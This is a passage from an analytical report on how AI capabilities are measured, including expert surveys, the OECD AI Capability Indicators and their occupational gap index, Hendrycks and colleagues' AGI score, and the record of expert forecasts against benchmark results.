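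More recent surveys have found similar divisions over language models. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected complete answers from 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent. The researchers largely agreed about what intelligence involves, with more than 80% choosing generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, but they were much more divided about whether the systems had these abilities.

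| Ability | Researchers who said current systems lacked it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 59% |
| Planning | 58% |
| Adaptability | 55% |
| Generalisation | 54% |
| Perception | 47% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 44% |
| Problem solving | 32% |

The survey's definitions partly explain the pattern. It defined problem solving as solving specific problems in a familiar domain, and generalisation as handling new types of data and situations. This resembles the distinction between narrow and general systems that divided the numeracy panel. The researchers were much more willing to credit AI with problem solving, the narrower ability.

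These figures do not measure how well AI performs. Researchers could only mark an ability as lacking or leave it unmarked, so they could not say that AI reasoned well in some settings and badly in others. An unmarked box could mean that the ability was present or that the researcher was unsure, and Højer and colleagues suspect that many were reluctant to state definitely what systems cannot do. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from universities, and those who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to call existing ones intelligent. The answers also describe the systems of two years ago, so an index should not use them to rate today's systems.

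Experts agree more easily on carefully limited statements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists tasks that most experts agree general-purpose AI could perform at the time. These include fluent conversation in many languages, coding for "narrow, well-defined software tasks", and graduate-level mathematics and science problems that are "well-posed" and "exam-style". The agreement depends largely on these qualifications, because without them the experts would have to decide whether AI can program or do science, and would again be imagining different tasks.

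Many of the best-known expert surveys collect forecasts rather than measure present ability. For example, The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports on a 2025 survey in which 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that this approach would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A researcher could hold that view while rating current models very highly on reading or mathematics. Forecasts combine any disagreement about what AI can do now with disagreements about future research, investment and timing, so they can't fill a gap in an index of current capabilities.

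They are still a useful guide to method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that different wordings of a forecasting question produce substantially different answers, much as the OECD found with its ratings. The review also points out that asking similar questions at different times can show how experts respond to new developments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that does this through monthly surveys. Its eighth wave returned to a question from the first about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A panel on present ability could do the same with a short, fixed set of tasks, and report returning members' answers separately from those of new members. This matters because, in the OECD's numeracy ratings, one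 returning member's new reading of the question turned a 70% into a 2%.

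## How have existing indicators combined tests and expert judgement?

The OECD AI Capability Indicators, released in beta in June 2025, are probably the fullest attempt so far to combine tests with expert judgement. Experts wrote a five-level scale for each of nine human abilities, gathered the test results they could find, and relied on their own judgement where they found none. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) gave individual AI models points for each of ten abilities and added up the points. The OECD's scales cover more of what people do at work, including physical tasks, but its ratings are harder to check.

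### Who wrote and reviewed the scales

The OECD developed the scales over five years with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists. Fourteen people wrote the social interaction scale, while Elena Messina alone wrote the manipulation scale and Christian Lebiere alone wrote the scale for knowledge, learning and memory. Several authors had worked on the project's earlier studies. Graham, who had matched language tasks to human competence in 2022, co-wrote the language scale. Ken Forbus, who had rated AI's numeracy in 2016 and 2021, co-wrote the problem-solving scale.

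In late 2024, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the scales. Some checked whether the nine scales together left anything out, and others each assessed one scale in their own field. The OECD revised the scales in response. Its June 2025 report gives no separate ratings by the reviewers, so readers can't tell whether a second group of experts would have chosen the same levels. The project's earlier rating studies did publish the spread of expert opinion.

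On all nine scales, level 1 describes things that AI mastered long ago, and level 5 describes a system that can do everything people can do with that ability. The levels in between mark qualitative changes in ability. On the manipulation scale, a level 1 robot moves cereal boxes from positions that someone has taught it, a level 2 robot picks up toy blocks from a table, and a level 3 robot sets the table for a meal.

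### The rating rule

AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. The vision scale shows how this differs from an average. Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead, who wrote that scale, selected 120 applications that did their job fairly well from a database of more than 600. According to the OECD, half of these were at level 2, substantial numbers were at levels 1 and 3, three were at level 4 and none were at level 5. Their average would be about 2, but the published rating is 3 because many systems perform robustly at that level, while the few at level 4 are not yet reliable enough.

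The rule suits a reader who wants to know what the best available technology can do. It prevents a few impressive demonstrations from raising the rating and many simple barcode scanners from lowering it. A hospital that wants to know how well a typical vision system works would learn more from the average.

The OECD's report contains two versions of the rule for assigning a level. In the overview of the ratings, the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of the capability described at a level. In the methods chapter, it writes that AI rated at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level, although any one system may lack some of them. The experts placed large language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3, because the models had many of the strengths described at level 3 but reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not keep learning. The language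 rating is 3 because the models met most of the level 3 description. Under the "all aspects" version, it would have been 2, unless other systems had the abilities that the language models lacked.

Metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge and reasoning, was another borderline case. The OECD reports in its chapter on the scales that José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3. The published rating is 2. There may be good reasons for rounding language up and metacognition down, but a reader who sees only a 3 and a 2 will probably assume a larger difference than the experts found.

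### The nine ratings

The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024. For each rating, the table also lists the main evidence and the systems the OECD names in its explanation.

| Ability | Rating (1 to 5) | Systems behind the rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o | Benchmarks for about 20 types of task |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Analysis of example systems |
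| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs and model checkers | Five to ten benchmarks per level, human tests, example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Leading language models | Three benchmarks, with each question rated for its demands |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | Analysis of how systems are designed |
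| Vision | 3 | Leading vision systems | 120 applications; ratings of 32 component skills |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | 11 benchmark tasks, none fully covering levels 4 and 5 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots; industrial automation | Literature, workshops and interviews |

No single system has this profile, which combines the language ability of GPT-4o, the planning of a logistics program and the movement of a factory robot. The planning programs behind the problem-solving rating are traditional symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and can beat people at tasks such as organising deliveries. The OECD put language models at level 3 for handling problems stated in everyday words, but nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could solve dependably. Adding up the nine ratings would therefore not describe any existing system.

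The creativity scale shows how much a rating can depend on one example. Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi, who wrote the scale, define level 3 by outputs that are valuable, novel and surprising. Their example tasks are winning video games with unexpected strategies, arguing a point successfully in a political debate, and composing an installation that combines visual art, music and interaction. AlphaZero found surprising strategies in board games, which is close to the first task, but it can't do the other two. The OECD considers language models typical level 2 systems because their outputs stay close to existing human work. That level 2 rating is the relevant one for a ministry interested in copywriters or illustrators, but it doesn't appear in the summary table.

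The vision ratings have the best-documented evidence, but not all of it comes from tests. For the 32 component skills, such as locating an object or analysing motion, the authors combined their own reading of the literature with a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. These sources gave much the same levels as the sample of applications. The agreement is encouraging, but the three sources are not fully independent, because ChatGPT learned from the literature that the experts had read.

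### Language, level by level

Language has more tests than almost any other area of AI. Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro built the scale from six dimensions: how well a system handles meaning, whether it works with speech as well as text, how many languages it covers, what it knows, how well it reasons, and how it learns. This is a shortened version of the OECD's level descriptions:

| Level | What the system can do | Typical tasks |
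|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in one language, using rules that people wrote | Keyword search |
| 2 | Produces grammatical text in major languages, with basic problem solving | Analysing sentence structure |
| 3 | Gets meanings right reliably, draws on many collections of text, and shows some logic and social reasoning | Scoring essays; classifying texts |
| 4 | Interprets context, covers a very wide range of languages, and learns continuously | Dialogue |
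| 5 | Handles style, tone and humour, thinks critically, and picks up a new language from little data | Describing videos; structured reasoning |

Researchers have well-established tests for the typical tasks at levels 2 and 3, and Graham covered all of them in the earlier review. Level 1 hardly needs testing because keyword search has worked for decades.

Benchmarks also exist for tasks at levels 4 and 5, but they cover much less of the level descriptions. For example, a high score on a dialogue test wouldn't show that a system learns continuously or copes with languages that have little written material. The OECD says that for most of the scales, tests are most common at the middle levels and experts had to estimate performance at the higher levels. The language scale fits this pattern fairly well.

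Even at level 3, no test produced the rating by itself. Tests can measure how many languages a model handles or how often it classifies a text correctly, but not whether wide knowledge makes up for weak reasoning. The experts decided that it did. The typical tasks are also only a rough guide. The experts put ChatGPT, a dialogue system, one level below the level whose typical task is dialogue, because it lacked other things described there. Apple's Siri, which also holds conversations of a kind, was at the low end of level 2.

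The link between tests and levels can also change. When researchers make a shared task harder, its typical level may rise, so the same score may correspond to a different level than before. Someone has to review these links at every update.

### Social interaction, level by level

The social interaction scale had far fewer tests to work from. Its 14 authors, who include Brian Scassellati and Ana Paiva, used seven dimensions. Embodiment, social memory and identity describe the setting of an interaction, since talking to someone face to face over several years is harder than answering one message. The other four are social skills: communication, handling emotions, perception and social problem solving. Again in shortened form, the levels in the OECD's report are:

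| Level | What the system can do | Example tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows a script, with fixed memory and identity | Detecting that someone is there |
| 2 | Recognises basic signals and emotions, and adapts slightly to past events | Recognising individuals; dealing with recurring problems |
| 3 | Reads body language, infers intentions and keeps a consistent personality | Taking turns at an intersection; managing simple group dynamics |
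| 4 | Understands motives, group roles and the intensity of emotions | Getting a waiter's attention; deciding when to interrupt a group |
| 5 | Fits into any social setting and adapts in real time | Learning new social norms; describing a scene from someone else's perspective |

The order of difficulty comes mainly from the authors' expertise. It seems reasonable that choosing when to interrupt a group is harder than taking turns at an intersection, but this is a judgement about what is hard for machines, and some of the other tasks could easily be ranked higher or lower. For example, a language model might describe a written scene from another person's perspective quite well but be unable to catch a waiter's eye.

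To rate current AI, the OECD compared well-known systems on all seven dimensions. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. AIBO had a body and basic perception and identity, but was worse than GPT-4o at social problem solving. The OECD put both at level 2, although their strengths are almost opposite, and the report gives no formula for combining the seven dimensions into one level. Publishing a level for each dimension alongside the overall level would solve most of this problem.

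According to the scale's description, another difficulty is that people tend to think AI systems are socially responsive even when they aren't. Experts who watch a robot dog or chat with a language model may be less easily fooled than other people, but they aren't immune. A benchmark with a fixed scoring rule would help, provided it didn't also rely on people's impressions.

### The limits that the OECD and its reviewers named

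The OECD's peer review identified several weaknesses. The most basic is the shortage of tests for social interaction, creativity and other abilities. Some existing tests are also relevant only to the lower levels. Creativity benchmarks, for example, mostly measure whether outputs are effective and varied. Robotic intelligence, the ability of a robot to act on its own in an ordinary environment, has several competitions but few benchmarks.

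Another weakness is that the human standard varies from scale to scale, which makes it risky to compare levels across them. At level 5, a vision system sees as well as a person, and a manipulation robot works as well as a skilled person. A level 5 creative system matches world-class human creators, while level 4 corresponds to the general population. Most people with good eyesight would therefore reach level 5 for vision, but almost nobody would for creativity. This also complicates the OECD's suggestion that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because a machine could equal an ordinary person at everything and still not meet that benchmark.

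The scales also overlap, so one weakness can lower several ratings. Social interaction involves language, problem solving and physical presence, which all have their own scales, and robotic intelligence involves nearly everything. The OECD gives the example of hallucination, where a language model invents facts. The knowledge scale has the solution at level 5. Critical thinking is also at level 5 on the language scale, but critical evaluation of knowledge is at level 3 on the metacognition scale. Different teams wrote these scales and had different views of how hard the problem is. If hallucination were solved, the effect on the ratings would depend partly on which team was right.

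All nine ratings are 2 or 3, largely because of how the experts built the scales. They put past achievements at the lower levels and unsolved problems at the upper ones, so the state of the art was bound to end up near the middle. The level 3 ratings for both vision and creativity don't mean that AI has come equally far in the two, or that the next step is equally hard. The OECD expects many researchers to disagree with its ratings and level boundaries.

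The scales don't yet cover groups of AI systems working together, and they stop at human performance, so they leave out abilities that people lack. The OECD included a draft of a tenth scale, for consciousness, in its technical report but not in the beta indicators.

### What became of the planned updates

In June 2025 the OECD announced that it would update the ratings at the beginning of 2026 and recruit a panel of experts. It would survey the panel every month about abilities that public benchmarks don't measure, an approach modelled on a University of Chicago survey of economists. It also planned to hold a workshop in 2026 to decide which levels most needed new tests, and to start developing those tests in 2027. Researchers would be able to submit benchmarks through a website for the OECD's experts to review.

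The OECD does not appear to have published updated ratings, any results from the monthly survey, or a report of the workshop. In June 2026, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page featured a new measure of how AI affects occupations and did not mention new ratings. The OECD may still be working on an update, since a project description hosted by the European Commission lists the team's two priorities for 2026 as keeping the indicators up to date and linking them to jobs.

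The delay is a serious problem for this kind of indicator. The published ratings still describe the systems of November 2024, and the OECD said when it released them that they needed updating to reflect the systems of 2025. Running a new model on an existing benchmark can take hours, but revising the ratings requires nine teams of specialists to find time to meet, read and agree. Even without a full revision, the monthly survey could have given some warning of which ratings were going out of date.

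### From capability levels to occupations

The OECD has made more progress in applying the indicators to work. In April, the OECD's conference session *AI's Implications for work* (2026) introduced a database of occupations based on the scales, and the exposure measure followed in May. The measure compares the level an occupation requires on each of the nine scales with the level AI has reached. The OECD turns the differences into an AI Capability Gap index, where a low value means AI is already close to the levels the occupation requires.

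The measure covers roughly 900 occupations. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) reports these values for groups of them:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

The gaps for billing clerks, bookkeepers and data entry keyers were at or near zero, while those for firefighters, psychiatrists and judges were among the largest. The kind of AI also matters, because some occupations are exposed mainly to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision.

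A small gap means that AI might be able to do the work, but employers may still not use it. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD expects the effect on jobs to depend also on costs, regulation and how organisations adopt AI. Demand can even rise when AI makes the work cheaper. InvestmentNews cites the economist Jeffrey Roach, who observed that American imaging centres were hiring in spring 2026 because AI had lowered the cost of scans and more patients wanted them, while demand for bookkeepers was falling.

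For example, in 2025 the OECD tentatively estimated the ability levels a teacher needs to adapt lessons to pupils' different needs and interests. The levels were 5 for language, 5 for social interaction and 4 for problem solving. Language is at level 5 because the teacher has to explain things clearly to pupils with different backgrounds and skills. AI is rated 3, 2 and 2 on these scales, so the gaps are 2, 3 and 2. If the index simply adds the gaps, the total is 7.

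An invented clerical job needs level 3 for language and level 2 for the other two abilities. AI meets every requirement, so the gap is 0. The next table shows both totals if some of AI's ratings are wrong by one level.

| AI's true levels | Gap for the teacher's task | Gap for the clerical job |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 7 | 0 |
| Language one level lower | 8 | 1 |
| Problem solving one level higher | 6 | 0 |
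| All three one level higher | 4 | 0 |

An error on one scale makes little difference for the teacher, whose task AI is a long way from doing in any case, but it changes the conclusion for the clerk. The OECD planned to separate work that AI could fully automate, because it has all the required capabilities, from work where AI has only some of them and might assist a person. If AI's language level is really 2, the clerical job moves from full automation to assistance.

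This error is plausible because the experts put language models on the boundary between levels 2 and 3. It would change the result for every occupation that needs level 3 or above, whereas a mistake about what billing clerks need would change only the result for billing clerks. If all office jobs need level 3 or above, the group's gap would rise from 0.8 to 1.8, close to the figure for production work. The finding that AI already matches clerical jobs therefore depends heavily on whether the rating rule is "most aspects" or "all aspects".

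Ratings that are too low have different effects. The OECD doesn't seem to have published newer ratings, so the exposure measure presumably uses those of November 2024. If AI has since moved up a level, clerical jobs with a gap of zero stay at zero, but occupations with larger gaps become more exposed. According to InvestmentNews, the OECD's own calculation found that if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, exposure would spread to computing and mathematical jobs, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. An out-of-date rating could therefore lead the measure to understate the exposure of a large group of professionals.

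Adding up gaps also treats all levels as equally far apart, which the scales were not designed to guarantee. And the total is the same whether AI falls one level short on three of a job's abilities or three levels short on one, so the gap for each ability is more useful.

### A score out of 100 for each model

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a testable definition of AGI. They define it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They chose what to test based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities.

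From this theory they took ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. Each ability has narrower parts with points of their own. Mathematics, for instance, is divided into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The researchers adapted tasks from human psychological tests and combined them with AI benchmarks to decide how many points a model earned. They published these scores for two OpenAI models:

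| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues use expert judgement mostly before testing, when they choose the theory, divide up the points and decide what performance earns them. The models' results then largely determine the score. In the OECD's method, experts write the level descriptions in advance and also decide at the end which one fits. The OECD can therefore rate abilities without tests, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues need a test for everything they include. They leave out physical skills, so their score is a poor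 guide to ability in nursing or plumbing.

Equal weights are open to criticism because it isn't clear why speed should count as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights are possible. The choice makes a moderate difference to the scores. Leaving out the storage of long-term memories would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 63%, while giving all three memory abilities double weight would lower it to 50%. GPT-4 would score 30% and 25% respectively. GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4 remains under either change, so it is better supported than the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to a particular goal.

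A total can also hide a crippling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but can't store new long-term memories, so it would work like a person with amnesia. A geometric mean would hardly be more informative, because it would have given GPT-5 a total of zero for a single zero score. Hendrycks and colleagues publish the ten scores with the total, and those scores are the better guide to what a model can do.

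A deeper objection is that the ten abilities come from patterns in human test results, which may not hold for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural place to start. This is a fair defence of using the list as a set of goals, but not of treating a high score as proof of a general ability.

The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same weakness. The OECD places AI at level 3 of 5 on its scale for knowledge, learning and memory, because language models know a great deal and can apply it to new situations, even though they can't learn in real time. Hendrycks and colleagues score knowledge and memory storage separately, and give GPT-5 nine points out of ten for knowledge and zero for memory storage. The separate memory score would be more useful than the OECD's combined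 level to a labour ministry looking at care work, where an assistant would have to get to know a client over several months.

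## When experts and tests disagree, which has been right?

AI systems have usually scored higher on tests than experts predicted. Experts have done better at spotting scores that exaggerate what a system can do. But an index needs ratings of present ability, and neither record is direct evidence of how accurate those ratings are. Hardly anyone has collected that evidence, which requires asking experts to rate a set of questions and then running an AI system on the same questions.

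### A direct check on 16 questions

In 2023, the OECD commissioned researchers to run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions from PISA, its test for school students. Its experts had rated 16 of the science questions the year before. The OECD compared those ratings with the results for GPT-3.5, which already existed when the experts rated the questions.

GPT-3.5 solved 12 of the 16 questions, including all of the easiest ones. The experts had given high confidence ratings to 11 of those 12 and 47% to the other. They had also rated two of the four questions that GPT-3.5 failed as likely solvable, at 55% and 62%.

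If any rating above 50% counts as a Yes, the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions. Someone who answered Yes every time without seeing the questions would have been right about 12. The experts gave only three ratings below 50%, two of them to questions that GPT-3.5 failed. If those three ratings had been assigned at random, at least two would have fallen on questions it failed about 14% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for a success rate of 13 in 16 runs from 54% to 96%, so the experts' true accuracy could be barely better than a coin toss or close to perfect.

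The three misses are also hard to interpret. A rating of 55% allows for failure nearly half the time. And the experts were rating what a large commercial project could build from current techniques, not GPT-3.5 as released, so such a project might still have solved a question that GPT-3.5 failed. The OECD concludes that experts can correctly assess the state of the art. The results fit that conclusion but are much too few to establish it. They also concern mostly written questions, which suit language models, so they don't show how well experts rate a robot's dexterity.

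### Forecasts for the adult skills test

The OECD also asked experts how AI would do in 2026 on PIAAC, its literacy and numeracy test for adults. Three members of the 2016 panel made forecasts, and so did all 11 members of the 2021 panel. The OECD reports the share of questions that most of them expected AI to solve:

| Questions | Forecast made in 2016 | Forecast made in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 91% | 100% |
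| Literacy, Level 4 and above | 80% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | 86% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 4 and above | 40% | 100% |

Nobody appears to have published PIAAC results for a 2026 model, but the indirect evidence on hard numeracy is fairly decisive. The hard questions require adults to combine several kinds of mathematical information, such as statistics and spatial relationships. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by August 2026, a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Such systems are very unlikely to fail 60% of the hard questions on a test for the general public.

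The 40% forecast was odd even in 2016, because it was lower than the full panel's rating of what AI could already do. The three forecasters, Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser, were the panel's most sceptical raters on numeracy. With only three people, the group had no one more optimistic to balance their views.

The 2021 forecast is probably close to the truth, though "all questions" is a strict standard. Many of the numeracy questions use pictures, and even the best models Kelly and colleagues tested got some simple prompts wrong, so a current model could easily miss a question or two on PIAAC.

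The 2021 panel split almost evenly over whether AI could already do the numeracy test, yet most of its members expected AI to solve every question within five years. They apparently found it easier to predict AI's progress than to judge its current ability. This is a problem for an index that relies on experts to assess what AI can do now.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

There is much more evidence on forecasts of benchmark results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

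| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic questions) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because both were too optimistic about green energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The four AI results are not independent evidence, however, because the same advance in language models lies behind all of them. Anyone who failed to foresee that advance would be wrong about all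 four.

Earlier forecasting contests had similar results. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the actual scores on tests such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of what forecasters had thought possible. That review finds that superforecasters were furthest off and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the same contests as showing that experts did worse than other forecasters. Both reviews agree that forecasters underestimated the scores.

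People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast five benchmarks for the end of 2025, and 421 people replied. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

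| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | about right |

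On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts were off by about 10 points on average. The large miss on Cybench occurred partly because many respondents thought developers would avoid announcing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly underestimated progress again. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR researcher calls software engineering forecasts made only a month earlier "much too conservative".

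Mathematics has produced the biggest surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). That forecast is compatible with success in 2026, but few of the panel can have expected it within about a year.

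Some forecasters have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario of extremely rapid AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Developments that company heads expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

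The error depends heavily on who is on the panel, so an index builder can't correct it by adding a fixed number of points to every rating. A trend line is a useful check, though. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat a simple program that extended existing trends. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the program. Many of the tournament's questions concerned things that change slowly, which favours such a program. Even so, a panel that expects a benchmark to depart from its trend should at least have to explain why.

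### How ratings go out of date

An expert's rating can be accurate when it is given but wrong by the time it is published. The experts who rated AI on PIAAC in December 2021 often had the language model GPT-3 in mind. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* notes that ChatGPT, built on an improved successor to GPT-3, appeared within a year. The OECD did not publish the ratings until 2023.

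Experts may also start from old information, because much of what they read is about old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how common such papers are. They searched a catalogue of academic papers for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 qualified as evaluations of a model. They could place the tested models on Epoch's capability scale for 12,668 of these papers, and they compared each paper's model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

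The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. The gap exists partly because newer models come out before researchers run their tests, and partly because researchers often choose a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is already available.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the testing dates. Only 18.4% of the papers they could examine in full state when the testing took place. Among the 746 papers that give a date and tested a model on the scale, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record their dates may choose models more carefully, so the true figure for the whole literature could lie between this and the overall estimate. By either figure, the typical paper tested a model that was behind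 the best.

About half of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts disclose whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. An expert who skims the abstracts could conclude that AI fails at diagnosis when the failure was that of a small model without tools. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests on newer models, and they caution that results from models behind the frontier aren't necessarily wrong. Some of the failures may persist in the best current systems.

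*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026) gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI and asked yes-or-no questions about them. People were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%. The study calls GPT-4o "a representative frontier model", but OpenAI had released it two years earlier, so the result is good evidence about GPT-4o but very weak evidence about the AI of 2026.

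The OECD's ratings date from November 2024, and two of them now look particularly doubtful. One is the rating of 2 for problem solving, where the OECD put language models nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could solve dependably. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has solved most of First Proof's research problems, and a language model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the OECD's description of language models is clearly out of date. That doesn't mean the rating should be 3 or 4, because the scale covers much more than mathematics, and it is hard to call a system dependable when it solved two of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 open problems.

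The other doubtful rating is the 2 for metacognition and critical thinking, which was based on language models of the GPT-4 generation. Metacognition includes knowing how sure to be, which is also a large part of forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. These are usually specialised systems, and general models are about six months behind. Good forecasts also depend on knowledge and on the software around the model, so the result can't be converted into a level, but it gives the OECD's specialists a strong reason to review this rating.

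### When the scores were too generous

High scores recently misled people about AI forecasting too, and reviewers found out why. Several developers had claimed that their systems predicted events as well as the best humans. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses, found that most of these claims relied on backtesting, in which a system "predicts" events that have already happened. The outcome may be in the system's training data, or the system may find it while searching the web. The claimed results did not hold up reliably on questions about the future. When the forecasting website Metaculus gave bots and professional forecasters the same live questions, the professionals won every quarter by a large margin.

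The reviewers were right about those tests, but their verdict did not remain true of AI for long. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably drawn level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its live test. In September Wilson (2026) reported the results of Metaculus's spring tournament in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The comparison was fairly clean because the professionals answered a third of the bots' questions and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots (*FutureEval Spring Results*). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew a year-old judgement that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By then a bot was leading Metaculus's summer contest, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

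A score can also overstate ability when no test material has leaked. In 2025, AI passed the human expert level on RE-Bench. Epoch AI warns that this doesn't mean AI can take over AI research, because the benchmark's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves enormous programs and many tasks at once.

### What to do when the two conflict

An index builder rating AI's forecasting ability in August 2026 would have had to weigh ForecastBench, which showed AI level with superforecasters, against objections from some specialists. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argued that few of the questions had resolved, and that the resolved ones tended to be short-range and drawn from statistical data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

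The simplest option is to publish the test result and the experts' view side by side. In this case the two hardly conflict, because the test covers short-range questions and the objection is about other kinds. Averaging "level with the best" and "unproven" would produce a middling score that describes neither. The drawback of publishing both is that readers who want a single answer don't get one. Nobody seems to have tested whether policymakers make better decisions when they have both.

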